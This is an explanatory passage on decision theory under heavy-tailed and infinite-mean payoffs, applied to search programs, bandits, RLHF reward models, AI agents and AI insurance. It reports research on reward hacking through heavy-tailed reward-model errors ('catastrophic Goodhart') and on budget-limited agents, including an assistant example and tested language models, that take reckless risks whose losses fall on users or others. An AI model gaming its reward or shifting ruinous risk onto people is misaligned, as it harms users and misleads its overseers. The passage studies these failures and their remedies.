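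The number of games needed is enormous. Even over a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that one payoff shifts the average by more than a dollar. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, doubts that long-run arguments have much force for agents who will never face a long run, and that doubt applies strongly here.

Weak expectations do not help with the Cauchy gamble either. The average of any number of independent Cauchy gambles has the same distribution as a single one, so averaging more of them never makes the result more predictable.

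### Stochastic dominance as a complete theory

Tarsney's own theory, which doesn't use expected values, permits an agent to choose any option that no other available option stochastically dominates. If the options are a sure 100 dollars, a St. Petersburg ticket, and a second ticket that always pays one dollar more than the first, the agent may take the 100 dollars or the second ticket, but not the first. Similarly, the agent may choose a sure sum over both the Pasadena and Altadena games, but may not choose Pasadena when Altadena is available.

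By itself, this theory permits too much. It allows an agent to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, since neither option dominates. Tarsney answers that the final result usually also depends on a background payoff that the agent does not know and cannot affect. For an investor this might be the rest of their wealth, and for someone who cares about total welfare it is everything else in the universe. Adding the same independent uncertainty to two options can make one dominate the other.

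Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or lose one, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any target x, a successful gamble raises the total to at least x if the background payoff lies in the 2 units just below x. A failed gamble lowers the total below x if the background payoff lies in the 1 unit just above x. The gamble therefore improves the chance of reaching x if the background payoff is more likely to lie in the first interval than in the second. This holds for every x if the probability density of the background payoff never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of 3 units.

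A Cauchy background with half its probability between −10 and 10 meets this condition. The gamble then raises the chance of a total of at least 0 from 50% to 51.6%, and the chance of at least −20 from 85.2% to 85.5%. A normal background would not work, because its density falls by ever larger factors in the tails. Tarsney proves that if the options have finitely many payoffs and the background's tails are exponential or heavier, stretching the background far enough makes the option with the higher expected value dominant.

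In ordinary choices, a gamble needs only slightly better odds to dominate than to be favoured by expected value. Suppose the chance of losing a life stays at one half. Expected value favours the gamble when the chance of saving two lives is above 25%. If the background has exponential tails and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, the gamble dominates when the chance of saving two lives is above about 25.2%.

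Long shots are harder to justify. With the same background, suppose an option loses one life for certain and has a small chance of saving a vast number. It can dominate doing nothing only if that chance is above about 0.6%, however many lives it might save. This gives some protection against Pascal's mugging without an arbitrary cut-off. But an agent that is more uncertain about the universe has a more spread-out background, which lowers the threshold and weakens this protection. Tarsney thinks it is conservative to estimate that half the probability lies within a range of a billion lives. With exponential tails, that would lower the threshold to about one in 700 million, or even further if the option costs only a few dollars instead of a life.

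Background uncertainty can also settle the firm's choice between the northern plant and the small southern one, in favor of the northern. Suppose the firm's other gains and losses follow an independent Cauchy distribution, with half the probability within 1 billion of zero. The firm's total loss is then more likely to exceed any given amount with the southern plant than with the northern one. The southern plant's advantage is limited to accidents costing less than 10 million, and the background is so spread out that the plant's much larger disadvantage above that level outweighs this advantage at every level of total loss. This assumes that the firm would bear losses of any size itself, which limited liability prevents.

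Tarsney uses a story to defend the odd-seeming claim that uncertainty about distant galaxies could affect what someone should do here. Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that, whichever he chooses, a box will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with half its probability within 10,000 of zero. The gamble then gives him a better chance of reaching every possible total, including 100 years, which removes the main reason for the cautious choice.

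Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance entirely, and suggests using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. This is safer than replacing expected value because dominance never contradicts finite expected values, so the backup only adds rankings where expected value gives none.

### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson argues that undefined expected values affect every choice for people who accept that a life has the same value whenever and wherever someone lives it, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in individual lives, and that the best option has the highest expected value.

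The argument uses a model of the distant future in which life exists in isolated clusters, for instance in galaxies that cosmic expansion has carried out of each other's reach. Each cluster can independently found new clusters or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The total value is the clusters' combined lifespan in years, multiplied by an average value per year that could be positive or negative. Wilkinson simplifies the resulting distribution to one he calls the Aquila game. Its density falls like |v|^(−3/2) in both directions, so each tail is as heavy as that of accident costs at the firm's southern site, and the mean is undefined.

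If an agent gives the model any positive probability, however small, the mean value of the whole future is undefined whatever the agent does, and expected value theory cannot rank saving a child's life above doing nothing. Wilkinson uses the same point to answer the objections that growth might be physically impossible or that one catastrophe could destroy every cluster. The agent would have to be certain of this to escape the problem.

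In this model, clusters must die out at exactly the rate they found new ones for the total to be certain to be finite and still have an infinite mean. If they die out faster, the expected total is finite. If they found new ones even slightly faster, there is a positive chance that life never ends and the total is infinite, a possibility that Wilkinson sets aside.

The argument does hold, however, when the rates are uncertain. Let d be the amount by which the rate of dying out exceeds the rate of founding. One initial cluster then produces an expected total of 1/d cluster-years. If an agent considers all values of d between zero and some maximum equally likely, the average of 1/d is infinite.

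Relative expectations can rank some of these options. If saving a child today leaves the distant future's probabilities unchanged, every quantile rises by the same amount, so saving the child is better. But relative expectations cannot compare two options that give humanity different chances of surviving to play the Aquila game. Weak expectations cannot assign a value to any of these options, because the average result spreads out as the number of plays grows instead of settling near one value.

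Wilkinson's solution is invariant value theory. It ignores an equally small fraction ε of the probability at each end of the distribution, calculates the mean of the rest, and lets ε shrink to zero:

IV(A) = lim ∫ v_A(p) dp, with p running from ε to 1 − ε.

The two sides of a symmetric gamble always cancel, so its value is its centre, which is zero for both the Cauchy gamble and the Aquila game. To compare two options whose separate values are infinite, Wilkinson applies the same limit to the difference between their quantiles. This makes reducing extinction risk an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad. Easwaran's principal value theory of 2014 is similar, but it cuts off payoffs below −n and above n instead of cutting equal probabilities from each tail. Meacham's extension can also handle changes in extinction risk.

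| Choice | Relative expectations | Weak expectations | Dominance, no background | Invariant value, with differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy gamble, or the same plus 1 | plus 1 | no ranking | plus 1 | plus 1 |
| Pasadena game, or nothing | no ranking | Pasadena | no ranking | Pasadena |
| Cauchy gamble, or nothing | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | tie |
| Northern plant, or small southern plant | northern | no ranking | no ranking | northern |

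One objection to invariant value is that the equal cuts are arbitrary. If we ignored half as much probability at the top as at the bottom, the Cauchy gamble would have a value of 0.22 instead of zero. Wilkinson replies that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble a value equal to its centre. That is a good reason to use them for symmetric gambles, but it is less clear why they should also decide between lopsided ones.

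The theory also violates the independence axiom. Agents that ignore small probabilities violate it too, which exposed them to a money pump. Wilkinson cites results showing that any theory of this kind must give up either independence or some other very plausible condition.

The theory also implies that if the future follows an Aquila game tilted towards good outcomes, even the slightest increase in the chance that humanity survives to play it is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. This is because the gain from a heavier upper tail has no limit, so it exceeds any fixed sum. Wilkinson finds this surprising and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has the same implication. The theory restores comparisons between options, but only by bringing back the recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Wilkinson also acknowledges that more complicated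 models of the future might defeat the theory, which would strengthen the case for making an agent sensitive to risk instead.

### Infinite values of different sizes

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) keeps expected values but measures them with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely many infinite numbers. A hyperreal number represents an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. Ord's basic infinite number, ω, represents 1, 2, 3 and so on. To value a positive gamble, Ord adds up its probability-weighted outcomes as far as 1, then as far as 2, then 3, and treats the sequence of totals as a single hyperreal number.

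By this method, an accident at the northern site has an expected cost of ln ω, and an accident at the southern site has a larger one, √ω − 1. These values show how the mean grows as the bound rises, so nobody has to choose a bound. A St. Petersburg ticket is worth about log₂ ω, and a half chance of a ticket is worth half as much. The Cauchy gamble is worth zero because the calculation runs from −ω to ω.

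Some sequences do not determine a unique value. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. Their value is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count and −ω/2 if the even positions do. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which positions count, but nobody can fully specify one, so Ord accepts only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. He acknowledges that an appropriate overtaking criterion gives the same comparisons. His method therefore adds information about how much better one option is than another, but no new rankings.

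The sizes are not fully reliable either. Every accident at the small southern plant costs a tenth as much as at the large one, so the small plant's expected cost should be about 0.1√ω, but the method gives about 0.32√ω. Ord admits that his method does not handle such rescaling cleanly, and suggests adding up quantiles instead. That would make the small plant's expected cost exactly a tenth of the large plant's, but it would change the large plant's expected cost from √ω − 1 to ω − 1.

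An agent that assigns infinite value to a gamble with only finite prizes will also make trades it is certain to regret. It would exchange a sure outcome worth log₂ ω for a St. Petersburg ticket, knowing that the ticket will pay less. Ord's best guess is that people should accept this and abandon the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. He also accepts that his method is reckless about small chances of infinite value, and suggests that morality may sometimes permit an agent to choose a worse option.

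Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, earlier proposed using surreal numbers, another system with infinite numbers of many sizes. Their method correctly ranks a coin flip between an infinite prize and 10,000 above a flip between the same prize and nothing, by 5,000. But their method is limited to finitely many states, so it does not cover the St. Petersburg lottery or a Pareto loss.

### Why prices cannot always add up

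Traders and insurers usually want the price of a bundle to equal the sum of the prices of its parts. They also want gambles with the same probabilities to have the same price, and a sure sum to be worth its face value. The expected value meets all these requirements when it is finite, but no price can meet them for Cauchy gambles.

Chen and Wang report a 2019 theorem by Puccetti and colleagues, which states that n standard Cauchy variables can add up to the constant nC if and only if C lies between −ln(n − 1)/π and ln(n − 1)/π. Three such variables can therefore add up to any constant between about −0.66 and 0.66. If they had a finite mean, the constant would have to be three times that mean.

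The gambles must be closely linked for this to happen. Their total can reach 0.66 only if an extreme gain of about 2R on one gamble coincides with losses of about R on each of the other two. Excluding such extreme cases restricts each gamble to payoffs between −R and 2R. With those lopsided limits, the mean of a Cauchy gamble is about 0.22 when R is large, which gives 0.66 for all three. Reversing every sign gives −0.66.

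Suppose a pricing rule assigns every standard Cauchy gamble the same price c. If a bundle's price is the sum of its gambles' prices, then 3c must equal 0.66 for the first bundle and −0.66 for the reversed bundle, which is impossible.

An agent that prices each gamble separately can therefore lose money for certain. Invariant value theory and Ord's method both value a Cauchy gamble at zero. If the agent gives away three such gambles with suitably linked payoffs, the recipient is certain to gain 0.66. With 1,001 gambles, the sure gain could be about 2,200. The agent can protect itself by valuing the whole bundle at once, but then the bundle's price may not equal the sum of the separate prices.

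Infinite means cause a similar problem. Tarsney discusses an example by Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne in which two St. Petersburg tickets depend on the same coin. If the first flip is heads, the first ticket pays 2 dollars and the second pays 4, 8, 16 or more, depending on later flips. If the first flip is tails, the payouts are swapped. Each ticket has the usual St. Petersburg probabilities, but the average of their payouts has the same probabilities as a St. Petersburg ticket with one dollar added to every payout.

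If a ticket's price p depends only on its probabilities and prices add up, the average must be worth both p and p + 1. No ordinary or hyperreal number satisfies p = p + 1, so Ord's finer infinities cannot avoid the conflict. Plain infinity satisfies it, but then the ordinary ticket and the better one have the same price. Lauwers and Vallentyne regard the example as an objection to stochastic dominance. Tarsney replies that averaging two gambles with infinite means can produce a better one. The same thing happens when an investor spreads money over independent Pareto gains with infinite means.

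Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had proved a more general result in 2009. Suppose an agent always prefers one gamble to another if it pays a fixed amount more in every state, and values the difference between two equally good gambles at zero. Then the agent cannot always be indifferent between two unbounded gambles that pay the same amounts with the same probabilities.

These results rule out a type of price but still allow rankings. They do not affect stochastic dominance, which assigns no prices. Colyvan's original state-by-state comparison is compatible with addition because it does not assume that tickets with equal probabilities are equally good. The conflict also disappears if contracts limit both gains and losses, because every mean is then finite. An insurer can therefore add up the expected costs of capped policies, however closely the risks are linked, but unlimited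 Cauchy risks have no expected costs to add.

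## Learning and searching agents with heavy-tailed rewards and costs

For some computer programs, the cost with an infinite mean is their own running time. A program that searches for a solution by trial and error may finish at once on one run and take days on the next, even though the problem is the same. Programs that learn from rewards have a related difficulty, because a few enormous rewards can distort what they learn. (The agents here are search programs, learning algorithms and language models. Run times count as losses, and rewards can be gains or losses.)

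### Run times with infinite means

*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) studies backtracking search, in which a program makes one choice at a time and undoes choices that lead to a dead end. One task was to complete a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. The program broke ties between equally promising choices at random, and the researchers ran it 10,000 times on the same grid. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

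Gomes and colleagues' estimates of α for eight cases ranged from 0.10 to 0.67, with standard errors below 0.02, so all of them imply an infinite mean. This is better evidence than insurers usually have, because researchers can rerun a program thousands of times under identical conditions. Strictly, the means are finite, because a program can explore only a finite number of possibilities. But that number grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and Gomes and colleagues note that programs generally don't reach it.

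They attribute the long runs to bad early choices. A few variables largely determine the rest of the solution, and a program that sets other variables first can spend a very long time exploring combinations that contain no solution. Problems with no solution did not show heavy tails, which fits this explanation, because no lucky early choice can shorten the search in those problems.

### Restarting a search

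The remedy is to abandon any run that reaches a cut-off c and start again with new random choices. If T is the time that one run would take, each attempt costs E[min(T, c)] on average and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c). The expected number of attempts is 1/P(T ≤ c), so the mean total time is

E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

This mean is finite for any cut-off c that gives a run some chance of finishing. If T is Pareto(0.5) and c = 4, an attempt takes 3 units of time on average and succeeds half the time, so the mean total time is 6 units.

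| Cut-off | Chance that a run finishes | Mean cost of a run | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.7% | 1.1 | 24 |
| 4 | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 100 | 90% | 19 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 199 | 201 |
| None | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The best cut-off here is about 2.9, which gives a mean of 5.8. Restarting also removes the heavy tail. With a cut-off of 4, the chance of needing more than 40 units of time falls from about 16% without restarts to 1 in 1,024, because ten attempts in a row would have to fail.

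Gomes and colleagues found the same pattern in a planning problem about moving packages by truck and aircraft. Solving it took an average of about 1,900 backtracks with a cut-off of 16, but about 148,000 with a cut-off of 4 and 308,000 with a cut-off of 128,000. Restarts cut the solution time from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. On a block-stacking problem that showed no sign of a heavy tail, restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

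Restarts can also help when the mean is finite. For Pareto(2) run times, restarting at a cut-off of 4 reduces the mean from 2 to about 1.87. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help whenever the mean is infinite, and for a broad class of long-tailed run times with finite means.

Choosing a good cut-off requires some knowledge of the distribution. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) recounts that Luby and colleagues proved a fixed cut-off is best when the distribution is known, and devised a sequence of varying cut-offs for when it is not. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, with every two runs of equal length followed by one twice as long. Its running time is within a constant factor of the best possible, but Gomes and colleagues found it often too slow in practice.

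### Why this cut-off works, and when it does not

The expected running time of one attempt, E[min(T, c)], has the same formula as an insurer's expected payment under a policy limit. A policyholder bears any loss above the limit, but when a program abandons a run, the remaining computation never happens, so nobody has to bear it. This might not hold for an AI agent that acts outside its own computer. If it stops halfway through changing a customer's database, someone may have to repair the damage, and the cost of the repair can also be heavy-tailed.

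Restarting also helps only if it gives the program a fresh chance of finishing quickly, which it cannot do if the problem itself is hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that attempt problems repeatedly until an automatic checker accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The chance that a randomly chosen problem remains unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so the mean number of attempts is infinite. Restarting on the same problem doesn't help, because every attempt is already a fresh start.

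Meir and colleagues instead have the model move to another problem after each failed attempt and return to the unsolved ones later. With an unlimited supply of problems, the average in this example falls to two attempts per solved problem. For a small Llama model on 164 programming problems, they estimated α at 0.34. At that value, a model that finishes each problem before starting the next needs nearly eight times as many attempts to solve twice as many problems. On a set of real software issues, their method solved the same number with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

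The savings come from solving the easy problems first. In a finite pool, solving every problem takes the same number of attempts in any order, so the method only postpones the hard ones. It suits a firm that wants to fix as many bugs as possible on a given budget, but doesn't help one that needs a particular difficult bug fixed.

Restarting can also throw away useful work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested coding agents with a shared limit of 75,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. After 20,000 tokens, a learned rule restarted the runs that looked least promising. The rule did between 0.7 percentage points worse and 2 points better than restarting runs at random. Letting every run continue solved more problems in all four settings. The main benefit of restarting is avoiding very long runs, which the token limit had already ruled out.

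### Learning which option pays best

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose mean rewards it doesn't know. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. Standard algorithms estimate each option's mean by averaging its rewards so far. When rewards are heavy-tailed, one huge reward can make a poor option look best for a long time.

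*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) therefore replaces the ordinary average with more robust estimates. One is a truncated mean, which counts observations above a threshold as zero. The threshold rises as data accumulate, so the estimate still converges to the true mean, unlike an estimate with a fixed threshold.

Another estimator is the median-of-means, which *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) credits to Nemirovsky and Yudin. The agent divides its observations into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Suppose nine rewards fall into the groups (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 90) and (3, 1, 2). The group averages are 2, 31 and 2, so the estimate is 2, whereas the ordinary average is 11.7.

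These methods require a finite moment of order 1 + ε, meaning that E[|X|^(1+ε)] is at most some number u, with ε between 0 and 1. A Pareto reward meets this condition only if α is greater than 1 + ε. The estimation error shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), so learning becomes very slow as ε approaches zero.

The ordinary average converges about as fast as the robust estimates, but it has a higher risk of being badly wrong. If the variance is finite, reducing the chance that the error exceeds its guaranteed margin from 5% to one in a million makes that margin about 220 times wider for the ordinary average, but only about twice as wide for the robust estimates. This matters for an agent that makes thousands of estimates and can be misled by any of them.

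*(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) gives the worst-case regret over T rounds with K options as roughly

K^(ε/(1+ε)) · (uT)^(1/(1+ε)).

Ignoring constants, the bound on total regret after a million rounds is about 1,000 when ε = 1, 10,000 when ε = 0.5 and 285,000 when ε = 0.1. As ε approaches zero, the mean remains finite, but the bound approaches linear growth in T, at which point it no longer guarantees that the agent's average performance improves with experience. If α is 1 or less, regret is undefined because calculating it would require subtracting one infinite mean from another.

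*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) analyses an algorithm that adapts to an unknown u, but its guarantees still require ε to be above zero. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) uses a mean-of-medians, which takes the median of each group of rewards and then averages those medians. This can work even when the rewards have no mean. For a Cauchy reward, it recovers the centre of the distribution, which is a sensible basis for comparing options. But a Pareto reward has no centre in that sense, so the estimate reflects typical payoffs and gives little information about the tail.

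An agent could also rank options by a quantile, which it can learn however heavy the tail is. About 3,500 draws are enough to place an estimate of the 90% quantile between the true 89% and 91% quantiles with 95% confidence. For a Pareto(0.5) gain, whose true 90% quantile is 100, that range is 83 to 123. An agent with this objective would learn to ignore differences between payoffs in the top 10%, so a designer should choose it only if those differences don't matter.

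### When the reward contains heavy-tailed errors

Even if an agent learns its rewards perfectly, the rewards may not measure what its designers want. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the scores, they penalize the language model for departing from its original behaviour. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

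KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities of response x before and after training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty is enough. They treat the score as the response's true value plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a much weaker condition than an infinite mean. A lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed in this sense, although its mean and variance are finite.

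Their main theorem assumes that the original model's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. It states that some change to the model can then raise the average score above any chosen level while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as desired. The proof makes extremely high scores slightly more frequent. Suppose the original scores follow Pareto(3), which has a mean of 1.5 and a finite variance, and consider two changes:

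| Responses made more frequent | Original probability | New probability | New average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 10,000 | 10^(−12) | 0.1% | about 16.5 | 0.02 |
| Scores above 1 million | 10^(−18) | 0.001% | about 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The second change gives the same average score with a much smaller penalty. If the high scores are due to errors, the responses are no better on average than before, since almost all of them are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With an exponential tail, moving probability c/t to scores above t adds about c to the average, but the KL divergence stays near c no matter how large t is.

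They also prove a result for selection without a KL penalty. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, responses chosen for extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones. An extreme score, like an unusually large total of insurance losses, normally has a single cause, and here that cause is the error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the true value as high as desired.

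The main theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve the responses. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 30,000 random sequences and for 16,000 responses from a Llama model were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set of plots was ambiguous.

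A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing dangerous. Giving the best response from this search 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but the larger one had only 7 billion parameters and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light tails also don't guarantee safety. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, training too hard against a reward model made responses worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true value.

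### Stronger penalties and bounded rewards

One response is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. The Rényi divergence puts more weight than KL on responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. At order 2 it is the logarithm of Σ P(x)²/Q(x). The two changes in the table have order-2 divergences of about 13.8 and 18.4, so raising the threshold increases this penalty, whereas it almost eliminates the KL penalty. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme scores better than KL did.

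The guarantee covers tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. These tails can be heavier than exponential but always have finite means and variances. The guarantee excludes every Pareto tail. For Pareto scores, by Hölder's inequality, a penalty of order r limits the average score if α is greater than r/(r − 1). That threshold is 2 for order 2 and 1.1 for order 11. No order works when α is 1 or less, because the original model already has an infinite average score.

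Another approach is to bound the rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each score with that of a reference response and applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the difference x. The result equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response. A score 3 points above the reference gives a reward of 0.95, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. A response that the language model uses 0.1% of the time can therefore add at most 0.001 to its average reward, however large the error in the response's score.

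The bound has to apply to each response separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if designers apply the sigmoid to the average score instead, a few extreme responses can still raise that average with almost no increase in KL divergence. All nearly optimal models would then be about as useful as the original.

Bounding rewards also causes harm when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which should take enormous profits and losses into account. Suppose its designers clip rewards to between -$1 million and $1 million. A trade with a 99% chance of gaining $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion then has an expected reward of $980,000, although its true expected result is a loss of about $9 million. Clipping is reasonable when extreme scores are probably errors, as with a reward model's score for a piece of text.

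### Agents that stop at ruin

The same distortion can arise without clipping if an agent's task ends when it runs out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget b that rises or falls with each reward. The process stops when the budget reaches zero, so a reward R counts only as max(−b, R), and the agent has limited liability, as an insurer's owners do.

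Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, which gains 1 for certain. It can give a moderate answer, with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Or it can give an extremely detailed answer, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100.

| Action | True expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 and one round left |
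|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant therefore chooses the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with small budgets tend to take excessive risks when few rounds remain. When many rounds remain, they become too cautious, because they would lose all later rewards if they were ruined. Agents with large enough budgets choose the action with the highest expected reward.

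A larger penalty does not correct the risk-taking. If the penalty for the worst outcome were a million instead of 100, the assistant would still count it as a loss of 10. The designer can instead reward a safe alternative, here by adding more than 8 to the value of asking for detail. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this kind of remedy works if some available action shares no possible outcomes with the risky one, but such an action may not exist. If the designer controls how the agent counts its losses, a simpler remedy is to make it count the full loss even after the process stops.

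Their model has finitely many outcomes, but the problem is worse when losses have an infinite mean. This is because the part of the loss that the agent ignores, and that its owner or other people must bear, then has an infinite mean too.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models on a small version of the problem. Each model started with 1 dollar and had three rounds. In each round it could take 1 dollar for certain or flip a coin to win or lose 10 dollars, and the game ended if it ran out of money. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 all chose the coin flip first when they could reason at length, but took the sure dollar when told to limit their reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length, also took the sure dollar. When the game had ten rounds, all five models took the sure dollar.

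If the player owes nothing after losing, the coin flip is the correct first choice, with an expected final amount of 6.88 dollars against 6.50 for taking the sure dollar first. If the player had to repay the debts, the same plan would be worth 1.25 dollars, while taking the sure dollar every time would give 4. The models played the game competently as described, so the danger is that someone will give a capable model a task description that omits losses others must bear. The researchers present the test as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

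### How language models value the St. Petersburg lottery

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg lottery. At the more random of two output settings, 26 models gave finite answers, with a median of 10 dollars. At the less random setting, 25 did, with a median of 20 dollars. Both medians are close to the modest amounts people usually offer.

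The resemblance mostly disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an expected value of 21 dollars. At least 25 models bid that amount at each setting. The original lottery never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays far more, so nobody should bid less for it. Yet the medians imply that at least 11 models did at the more random setting. Huang and colleagues count a higher bid for the shortened game as a sign that a model isn't reasoning as people do, but it is also a more basic mistake because it violates stochastic dominance.

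In other versions, many models bid recklessly. When the prompt stated how much money the player had, 13 of the 28 models bid nearly all of it. A player who pays 10,000 dollars for a ticket has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting the money back. When the prompt offered 100 plays and a total of 10,000 dollars, about half the models bid the maximum of 100 dollars per play, which would give the player less than a 2% chance of breaking even. Asking the models to imagine being human left 65% of their response patterns unchanged.

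Language models follow expected value more consistently in ordinary gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a sure amount 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 84% and 11% of the time, and the older GPT-4o mini 83% and 54%. The two studies suggest that many models calculate an expected value when it is finite and decide some other way when it is not.

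The results of Huang and colleagues don't show what that something else is. The lottery is famous, so a model may have learned that 10 or 20 dollars is a normal answer. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning for most models and asked for a single number, whereas an AI agent at work can usually reason at length and run calculations. A better test would use unfamiliar choices in which one option clearly dominates, such as the firm's northern and southern sites, because a model could not rely on a remembered answer and the right choice would not be in dispute.

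## Insurance, liability caps and operating limits for AI systems

Three groups decide how much of an AI system's potential loss to accept: the developers who build the system, the firms that deploy it and the insurers who cover them. Each can set a limit of some kind. An insurer can limit what it pays, a legislature can limit what a developer owes, and a firm can limit what its AI agents are able to do. Only some of these limits make the loss smaller. (The agents here are developers, deploying firms, insurers and governments, and "AI agent" means a system that acts with little supervision. All outcomes are losses.)

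### What insurers do with AI losses

Most of the insurance that now covers AI losses does so by accident. Ordinary policies for general liability, professional mistakes and cyber incidents have paid for harm involving AI because they didn't exclude it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind. Insurers have not priced this exposure, and many can't tell how much of it they have.

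Some insurers are now excluding AI risks from their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most US liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The second applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third to injury and damage from products and completed work. Several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expects that nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

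Verisk's exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). If an engineer asks a chatbot to draft a maintenance manual and a worker is later hurt, the insurer and the policyholder could disagree about whether the injury arose out of generative AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

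Insurers still vary in how they handle AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies did not mention AI in September 2026. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

A firm can also buy dedicated AI cover, either on its own or as an addition to an existing policy. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million, which they consider one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments. If a firm's AI losses were Pareto(0.5) in millions of dollars, a policy with a $50 million limit would pay about $13 million per loss on average, but 14% of losses would exceed the limit. An exclusion is equivalent to a limit of zero.

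*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk. A policy limit meets that criterion for a single contract. It protects the insurer much less if one event can trigger thousands of contracts on the same day.

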